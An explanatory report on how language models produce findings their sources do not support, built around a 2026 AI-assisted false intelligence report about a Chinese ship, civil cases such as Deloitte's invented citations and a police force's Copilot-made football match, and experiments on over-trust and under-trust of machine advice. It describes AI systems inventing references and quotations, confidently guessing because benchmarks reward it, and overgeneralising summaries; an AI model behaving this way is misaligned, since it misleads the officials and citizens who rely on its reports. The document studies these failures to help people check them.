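At Minab, the record was wrong before any software processed it. A language model can also produce a false finding from accurate records. It makes an analysis error when it either states something the sources don't support or omits something in them that would have changed the finding.

The test is whether the sources support the model's output, not whether the output is true. Suppose a model summarises Maria Keller's benefit file and writes that she left her job in May. If the file contains no leaving date, the statement is unsupported, even if she did leave in May. If the file wrongly lists her as employed and the model repeats this, the summary is false but the model has made no analysis error. People often call unsupported statements "hallucinations", a word that covers several faults with different causes.

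### How a model departs from its sources

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question *q*, the retrieved documents *D* and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *q*, *D*) = P(*x*₁ | *q*, *D*) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *q*, *D*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁, *q*, *D*)

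Giving a language model source documents usually improves its answer because it makes words that agree with the documents more likely. But the calculation doesn't test whether the documents support the finished sentence. If they don't contain the answer, the model can still complete the sentence with words that were common in similar training text.

Suppose a ship's manifest lists forty vacuum pumps. Dairies, hospitals and uranium enrichment plants all use vacuum pumps. If an analyst asks a language model whether the cargo could be connected to a nuclear programme, the wording of the question makes an answer about enrichment more likely. Once the model has written that the pumps are "consistent with" enrichment, that phrase becomes part of the input for every later word, and the model may treat the connection as established in the next paragraph.

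Training can also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Developers who tune their models to do well on the usual tests therefore tend to get models that guess.

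A model can also connect unrelated sources. Retrieval picks passages because they resemble the question, so a search about one ship can return passages about several. Suppose one passage lists the pumps, and another records a phone call in which someone promises a laboratory a delivery by sea. The model may write that the ship is taking the pumps to the laboratory. A reader who looks up the pumps and the delivery will find a source for each, but no source connects them. When record-matching software makes a connection like this, it at least calculates a weight that a clerk can inspect.

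A summary may omit the passage that matters, such as an invoice showing that a dairy ordered the pumps. The retrieval system may not have fetched the invoice, the software may have cut the file off before that page, or the model may have received the invoice and not used it. Checking the summary sentence by sentence won't reveal the omission, because every sentence can be accurate.

### Why a fluent summary is hard to check

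An intelligence file normally contains separate reports, each with its own date and origin, and some with a warning about the source. A summary turns them into continuous prose in which a well-documented fact and a guess sound alike. The reader can't tell which statement came from which report, or whether several share a source.

Unsupported statements also take the longest to check. Suppose a summary is based on forty documents. A reader can confirm a supported statement by finding one passage, but to establish that a statement has no support, she has to search all forty documents, which takes 200 minutes at five minutes each. She probably won't do this for a statement that sounds plausible, particularly if she has already checked three others and found them correct.

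### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how an error of this kind nearly led to a military operation. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and officials called off the operation only shortly before it was due to begin.

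The report came from an analyst at a special operations command. The analyst had intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot "fused together" open-source information and secret signals intelligence from government holdings, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, then circulated the result.

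CNN had four unnamed sources, but not all of them described every part of the episode. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the clearest breakdown:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | two |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | two |
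| The report was "entirely false" | one |

Journalists, like language models, can drop a qualifier when they condense a text, and some retellings lost these distinctions. Ynetnews attributes the account of the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. A headline in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* calls the components "nuclear arms on board".

The retellings also disagree about who said that the report "almost started a war", the best-known quotation. Israel National News attributes it to the source who called the report entirely false, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes it to another source. Either way, it is one person's opinion. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that there is too little public evidence to tell whether boarding the ship would have led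 to a clash with China. It seems much more certain that boarding it would have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

### What is still unknown about the ship

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and did not specify where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The ship's name and the date are not public either. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions, so no official has confirmed the story on the record.

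Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. It may have been a commercial product or a government one, though the distinction may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, is one candidate because more than 1.3 million personnel used it in its first five months, according to TechRadar. But The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that it isn't clear whether the analyst used it.

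Accounts also differ on how the chatbot got the signals intelligence. Most describe the chatbot as combining the material itself, but The Indian Express writes that the analyst fed it a mixture of classified and open information. If the chatbot searched government databases, the analyst might never have seen the passages behind its answer. Failing to compare the answer with those passages would be harder to excuse if the analyst had pasted them in.

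The type of error is uncertain too. The chatbot may have read too much into an ordinary item on the manifest, as in the example of the pumps, or connected the ship with signals intelligence about a different shipment. It may also have left out a document that explained the cargo. All three would fit the description of a chatbot that combined sources and misidentified the material. If the original intelligence about the manifest was wrong, the error would partly be in the data, but none of the accounts suggests this.

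How officials found the mistake is also unclear. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says only that they reviewed the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it. Perfil adds that they returned to the original data and found inconsistencies in the identification of the cargo. No account explains what prompted the review. It may have been a routine step before any boarding, which would probably catch the next false report too. If it instead began with one officer's lucky suspicion, the next false report might be missed.

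### What the second use of AI did to the report

The first use of AI produced the false finding, and the second made it look like ordinary intelligence. Someone reading an answer in a chat window knows that a chatbot wrote it. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) argues that the next person to receive the finding may not know this, because it comes through an analyst and in the proper form. The article calls this a kind of "authority laundering".

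Suppose, using invented rates, that nine in ten standard intelligence reports about cargo are right, but only three in ten unchecked chatbot answers are. Someone then puts a chatbot's answer that a ship carries nuclear components into the standard report format. An officer who sees only the format would reasonably take the answer for a standard report and estimate a 90 percent probability that the ship carries them. The correct figure is still 30 percent, because changing the format added no evidence.

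The new format probably also removed details that would have helped him doubt it. He could not see what the analyst had asked, so he could not tell whether the question had suggested the answer. Any hedges in the chatbot's reply may have disappeared in the rewriting. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the result as "formatted like any other" report, and commanders treated it as accurate.

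Without AI, the analyst would have had to set out each claim and its basis to write the report, and might have noticed that nothing in the sources identified the cargo as nuclear. A person could still have typed the same false finding into the same template. It is not known whether the analyst suspected an error. Defense One cites Wharton researchers who found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results.

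Asking for confirmation might not have helped much either. If an officer had phoned Hawaii to ask whether the command there had intelligence on the ship's manifest, the command would have said yes. He might have taken this as support for the finding, although the chatbot had drawn its conclusion from that same intelligence. To check the finding, he would have had to ask what the manifest listed.

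A label such as "a chatbot identified the cargo; nobody has checked this against the manifest" could have prevented some of this, because readers would have known what to check. But officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different safety standards, and that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information. A label also stops being useful if every report carries it because every analyst uses AI for formatting, so it has to distinguish software that supplied the finding from software that only arranged the text.

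People did stop the operation, as defenders of human oversight can fairly point out, but people were also involved at every earlier stage. One person asked the question and another approved the preparations, and the error still led to a planned boarding. Taking a few hours to check the manifest at the beginning would probably have done little harm, unless the ship was about to reach port, because a cargo ship is slow and aircraft can follow it.

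One of CNN's sources said that this was not the only such error in the intelligence agencies since the tools spread, but gave no number. One source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster," and several veteran intelligence officials said that it increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly.

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the ship report and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure, and their letter refers only to a "potential" hallucination. Two House Democrats also cited the ship in a letter about President Trump's use of chatbots. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform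 military operations questioned by House duo* cites National Archives advice that agencies should keep AI usage and results as records when they rely on them for decisions. If the analyst's chat log still exists, an inspector could use it to find out what the analyst asked, which passages the chatbot received and what kind of error it made.

### The same errors in civil government

The public can learn more about similar errors in civil government, because the people responsible had to explain them. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had supplied intelligence about the risk of disorder that included a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place.

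An officer had apparently been trying to find out when Maccabi last played in Britain. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the information came from a web search and that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, saying that the false match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The police and the advisory group both relied on the answer, and the mistake was discovered only after the decision, when people outside the force examined the evidence.

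A quick look at a list of fixtures would have shown that the match never took place. But the officer may have seen no reason to check, since a match between two well-known European clubs is plausible. Removing the match from the file might not have changed the decision, because the force had other arguments for the ban. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the evidence and concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force. The force was therefore less likely to question an invented match that supported its view than one that contradicted it.

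In the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the main problem was text that the model never received. In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program that used a language model to find contracts that Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported its findings in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025). Lavingia instructed the model to label a contract "munchable" if, among other things, it did not directly support patient care.

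The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. In longer contracts, a description of how the work helped patients could easily come after that point. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. At that value, the contracts would have totaled more than $37 billion, so a quick look at the total might have exposed the mistake.

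The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, so the cancellations don't prove that anyone followed the model blindly. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend that someone simply act on his code's output. Reporters and the outside experts they consulted were able to identify the flaws because they had the code and the prompts. The list of flagged contracts alone would not have shown that the model had been given only their opening pages.

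Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a colleague whose field he knew. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

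In the corrected version, which appeared in October 2025, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with gaps in traceability and documentation, but it did not state outright that AI had invented the references. The news site Ars Technica counted 127 sources in the new list, down from 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

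The department may be right about the recommendations, since reviewers can reach a sound conclusion from their own work and add poor references afterwards. But the references were supposed to let readers check the argument without trusting Deloitte. Rudge noticed the false book because he happened to know the supposed author's work. A civil servant without that knowledge would have had to search for all 141 titles, which would have taken almost five hours at two minutes each.

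### Measured error rates in summaries

To measure how common these errors are, researchers ask models to summarise documents and compare each statement with the source. In *From Single to Multi* (2025), Belem and colleagues asked five models to summarise what several documents had in common on a particular topic. On average, up to 75 percent of a summary's content lacked proper support, and errors were more common towards the end.

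This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the statements were false. The researchers examined more than 700 of them by hand and found that most errors came from ignoring instructions or writing something too general. The second part of their experiment is more worrying for intelligence work, because an analyst who asks about a nuclear link needs to be told if the files don't mention one. When the researchers asked for summaries on topics that the documents did not cover, GPT-4o still produced one about 44 percent of the time.

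Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a larger automated test of how accurately language models summarize documents. In November 2025 it introduced a version with more than 7,700 documents, some around 24,000 words long, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Another AI model checks whether the source document supports each summary. The best systems had error rates of around 3 percent, but several advanced models, including GPT-5, exceeded 10 percent. The checking model also makes mistakes, so small differences between systems mean little.

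Even the lower rates matter in a large organisation. If 10 percent of summaries contain an unsupported statement and the errors are independent, an officer who writes a brief from five summaries has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of using at least one that contains such a statement. At 3 percent, the chance is 14 percent. Many of those statements will be harmless, but neither test measures how many would change a decision.

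### Newer models and linked citations

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that were broader than those in the originals. For example, a summary might state that "the treatment works" when the researchers had written that it worked in the patients they studied. The odds of such a generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those written by people, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem.

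Vectara's results support the same conclusion, since models that reason at length before answering often did worse on its test than simpler ones. A plausible explanation is that these models add their own inferences, which helps with mathematics problems but not with faithful summaries. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies, so the percentages probably don't describe today's systems. The studies still show that a model's improvement on other tasks is weak evidence that its summaries have become more faithful, so an agency would have to test the current model on its own documents.

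Linked citations make errors quicker to find. If each of the twelve statements in a summary links to the relevant passage, a reader can check them all in about twelve minutes, at a minute each. Without the links, she would have to search forty documents to discover that a statement has no support.

A linked source may not support the statement that cites it. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated seven models' answers to medical questions, using about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50 and 90 percent of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search performed best, since it could retrieve pages instead of recalling their addresses from training. But about 30 percent of its statements had no support in the cited source, and nearly half its answers contained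 at least one unsupported statement.

Software can confirm, without any judgement, that a cited document exists and that quoted words appear in it. These checks would have caught the invented works and the false quotation in Deloitte's report. Software can also reject a contract that exceeds the model's limit instead of cutting it off without warning. Errors of inference are harder to catch. If the ship report had linked each claim to a passage, an officer could have seen what the manifest listed, but he would still have needed someone who knew the material to tell him whether it had anything to do with nuclear weapons.

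## Over-trust and under-trust in machine outputs

A wrong finding does harm only if someone acts on it, so the damage depends partly on how readily people accept the software's output. Automation bias, or over-trust, is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Algorithm aversion, or under-trust, is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is right.

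Over-trust leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she stops someone's payments because the software merged that person's file with a stranger's. An analyst makes an error of omission if he misses a launcher at the edge of a picture because he looked only inside the boxes the software drew.

Over-trust and under-trust can both contribute to fatal accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot air defence system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice had favoured the automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft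 as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement.

### Reasonable reliance, inattention and obedience

Horowitz and Kahn define automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies, so accepting a wrong output is not always over-trust. Suppose a caseworker knows that an automated record check was right in 998 of the last 1,000 comparable cases, and that checking by hand would take her a day. If she accepts the next result and it is wrong, her reliance was still reasonable. If the software is right only six times in ten, accepting its result unchecked is over-trust, even when the result happens to be correct.

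Inattention and obedience can both look like over-trust. A tired analyst may approve a machine's wrong label that he would also have approved in a colleague's handwritten note. An officer may doubt an output and still act on it under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are responsible, and the operator may have no bias.

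At Minab, staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence probably trusted it too much. Commanders reportedly overrode alerts about old records, but they may have done so out of haste rather than distrust.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If people accept a wrong finding just as often when it carries a human analyst's name, they are too trusting of analysis in general, not just of machines. If they catch the mistake once they are paid to be accurate, the problem was probably lack of effort.

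### Two rates

To measure over-trust and under-trust, researchers need to know how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the correct decision, and rejecting right advice always leads to a mistake, then

share of decisions that are mistaken = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*r*

where *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and *r* is the share of right outputs that they reject. The table applies this to 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

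| Reviewer | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Accepts 40% of wrong outputs, rejects 10% of right ones | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |

The reviewer who uses her judgement makes more than twice as many mistakes as the one who accepts everything. Whether she is the better reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If striking a wrong building is ten times as bad as passing up a real target, her 20 wrong strikes and 95 missed targets do 295 units of harm, while his 50 wrong strikes do 500. If it is only twice as bad, her mistakes do 135 units of harm and his do 100. An experiment that reports only one of the two error rates therefore can't show whether people use a system well.

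### Cadets and the public

The best-documented military comparison uses a task from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst, how much testing that adviser had supposedly undergone, and whether the recommendation was right.

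In the survey, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little were prone to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most experience. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the quiz questions about AI correctly, so hardly any were experts. The survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so it is better evidence about how novices approach an unfamiliar technology than about today's analysts.

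In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone had 7 or 10 seconds per picture. The published comparison of errors uses only the easier pictures, in which participants could check all three features for themselves.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These shares understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as sex and skill at the task. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 percent, but even at the top of that range they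 were considerably harder to mislead than the public.

The study's figures for under-trust need more caution. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The AI was right in only about half the trials, so these figures would mean that people rejected its advice about nine times in ten when it was correct. However, the study counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer, so the figures probably include many trials in which participants had already answered correctly.

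The cadets received right advice in about 258 trials and switched their answer in about 29 of them. If they were as accurate in the test as in the practice rounds, where 77 percent of their answers were correct, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of these trials. They therefore rejected the right advice in roughly half of the trials where they needed it. On the same assumption, they gave up a right answer for wrong advice about one time in ten. By these rough estimates, under-trust still seems to have been the more common problem, but by much less than the published percentages suggest.

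The experiment provides little evidence about errors of omission, because every participant who could revise an answer had first received advice. It also used a task that a careful person could get right by looking at the picture, which an officer examining a satellite image of a roof often can't do.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a military targeting decision-support system and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

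Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. He writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. His main complaint is that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations without testing whether they do.

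He is right to ask for evidence, and a large military sample is a serious challenge to that assumption. But comparing two sources doesn't show how often people approve wrong targets. Suppose officers approve 80 percent of wrong targets when a colleague recommends them and 70 percent when the software does. The comparison would show aversion to the software, yet the officers would still approve most of its wrong targets.

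The experiment was also a survey with simulated decisions, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Approving a bad strike killed no one, and no commander was waiting for a list of targets. The study is good evidence that military staff can be more suspicious of software than of colleagues, but much weaker evidence about how they act after reviewing many targets in a real campaign.

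### When people ignore the machine

An Australian experiment found neither over-trust nor under-trust. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely operated weapon. Each cadet watched 12 filmed scenes of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared, who might be aiming a rifle or holding a camera or phone. Some scenes had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

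Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference. The researchers suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It still suggests that a wrong label does little harm when the person can see the object clearly, which is when the label is least needed.

### The wrong AI assistant

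The strongest evidence of over-trust comes from experiments on civilians solving puzzles. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

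Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The table shows what participants did on the puzzles for which they consulted the chatbot.

| Experiment and condition | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
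| First, no time limit | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% | 19.7% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% | 32.6% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 80.0% | 12.4% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 57.7% | 7.8% |

The 80 percent figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. In the first experiment, people consulted it on only about half the puzzles, and many who followed its wrong answer would have chosen the same answer unaided. The share of puzzles people solved is a better measure. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 percent, while those with one solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be accurate and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, so bad advice lowered scores by about 14 percentage points.

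People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. The preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. This is a concern for a benefits office, because a caseworker who says "I don't know" can send the claim to an investigator.

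### What the time limit did

In the Wharton time-limit experiment, people followed wrong AI advice slightly less often under time pressure (72.3 percent) than without it (74.6 percent). Press accounts have made the time limit sound more harmful than this main result suggests. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, writes that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that users would surrender to a faulty AI system rather than override it. That figure is in the preprint, but it comes from a separate analysis that pools several experiments, and its plausible range runs from almost no change to nearly ten times the odds.

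Both results can be true because the pooled analysis measures successful corrections. Some people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but then gave another wrong answer. Under time pressure, this happened on 13.8 percent of the puzzles with wrong advice, about 8 percentage points more than without it. The share of these puzzles that people solved after rejecting the advice fell by about 12 points, to 6.2 percent. Time pressure therefore made people worse at finding the right answer once they doubted the chatbot, but did little to make them follow its advice more often.

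The time limit also made people reject correct advice more often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time before entering an answer. Even so, when the chatbot was correct, its regular users solved 71 percent of the puzzles under the time limit, compared with about a third for people working alone under the same limit. This supports the military argument for using AI under time pressure, if the system is usually correct.

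Failed corrections are a particular concern for a headquarters, because an officer with 7 minutes for each finding may suspect that something is wrong with a target but not have time to discover that it is a school.

### Civil servants and police officers

Experiments in Dutch government have found little general over-trust but some selective trust. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

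In the second experiment, which had 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the scandal over false fraud accusations against Dutch parents who received childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the same test might give a different result at another time.

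Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just Like I Thought'*, tested Dutch police officers with a mock crime-prediction system and found that they trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. An average acceptance rate can hide this pattern. A caseworker might reject nearly all wrong flags on people she considers honest but accept nearly all wrong flags on people she already suspects, and her average would look moderately careful. West Midlands Police made the mistake of accepting false information that suited their view when they relied on an invented football match to support their case for a ban.

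### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The Israeli and Dutch civil-service experiments tested whether people trust software more than they trust other people. The Wharton experiments measured how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answer, with no human adviser for comparison. Someone could trust chatbots slightly less than colleagues and still follow most of the chatbots' wrong answers.

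How people receive advice also affects whether they follow it. The Wharton participants chose to open the chatbot, so many of them were probably stuck or wanted to save effort. The cadets got advice they hadn't asked for, after committing to an answer. People who have already decided are less likely to switch, which protects them from wrong advice but also makes them ignore right advice. An analyst who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying resembles the Wharton participants, while an officer who has studied an image before seeing the software's label is closer to the cadets.

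Participants also differed in how well they could judge the answer themselves. The Australian cadets could see the rifle, and the West Point cadets could compare the wings with a guide. In the Wharton experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, while those who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow it. Knowledge of the subject may help more than knowledge of AI. For example, an expert on vacuum pumps who has never used a language model could still doubt a report that mistakes dairy equipment for nuclear equipment.

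High stakes seem to make people more cautious, as the Israeli results on collateral damage suggest, whereas a mistake in a puzzle does almost no harm. But this caution depends on seeing the possible harm. The entry for the school in Minab described a military facility, so an officer reading it had no obvious reason to think of children. A person who hesitates over every strike with a high estimate of civilian harm may quickly approve one for which wrong data have produced a low estimate.

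Advice in all these experiments was wrong much more often than a useful system's would be, about half the time in the aircraft task and the Wharton studies. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found in a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, that people made more over-trust errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who handles 50 in a shift will see about one wrong output every two shifts, and she has far less reason to stay suspicious than a participant who has just noticed wrong advice. Rates from these experiments may therefore understate over-trust in a system that normally works well.

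Participants in the military experiments also knew whether the advice came from software. The officers who received the false report about the Chinese ship apparently did not know its source, so even strong distrust of AI would not have protected them. Algorithm aversion can reduce errors only when people know that a machine produced the output.

Finally, people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. A participant who sees a targeting system in an experiment may guess that the test is about over-trust, particularly in Israel, where reports about the Lavender system had already made over-trust a public controversy. An officer at work expects the system to be right and has other things to do. None of these experiments measured behaviour after months of routine use, when someone who was sceptical at first may accept the system's outputs out of habit.

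### Training, bonuses and feedback

The West Point study did not test any training, though its result has encouraged hopes that training can reduce over-trust. Defense One reported it under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. The study compared cadets with a group that differed in many other ways. The cadets took the test three years later, were more often male, and had done far better in the practice rounds (77 percent correct, against 52 percent). Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences and still found a gap, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it.

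The cadets knew more about AI, but once the researchers accounted for the difference between the groups, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is slight evidence against the explanation that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Their advantage may come from military training in general, from the kind of student West Point admits, or from something the survey didn't measure. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". To test the training's effect, the academy could randomly choose half of a class to take the AI course first and give everyone the aircraft task before the other half starts.

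The third Wharton experiment is better evidence that people can improve, because it assigned participants to the conditions at random. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. These participants still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

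The bonus and the feedback came together, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Feedback would be hard to provide in war, where a headquarters may never learn who was in a building. A benefits office could provide it more easily by telling caseworkers how their investigated claims turned out, although the results might arrive months later.

### Confidence labels and explanations

The cadets switched answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6 percent). The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Heeding such a label is sensible if it reflects real performance, but in this experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the label could not help the cadets find the correct answer.

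This label described the whole adviser and gave no score for individual answers, so it doesn't show what would happen if Maven displayed "91 percent" beside one building and "62 percent" beside another. Shaw and Nave suggest that confidence scores and warnings of uncertainty might encourage people to think, but they tested neither. Poorly calibrated scores could also do harm, because people who respond to them would follow the wrong answers with the highest scores.

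Explanations have had mixed effects. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the gap between the software and the human officers and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Closing the gap is useful if the software is reliable, but if an explanation makes people more willing to approve every recommendation, they will also approve more of the wrong ones. The Dutch police experiment found that explanations had no effect on trust, while *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that they can reduce overreliance.

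The most likely reason for the difference is that some explanations make an answer easier to check, while others only make it more persuasive. The Wharton chatbot explained its wrong answers, and people still followed most of them. A reviewer can check a dated photograph of a building for signs of civilian use, such as a playground, but she cannot test a statement that the building "shows a pattern consistent with military use".

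### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see what the machine recommends. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs, which it calls cognitive forcing functions, on tasks involving images. In one, participants had to give their own answer first and could then revise it. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they asked for it. The study found that such designs can reduce over-reliance.

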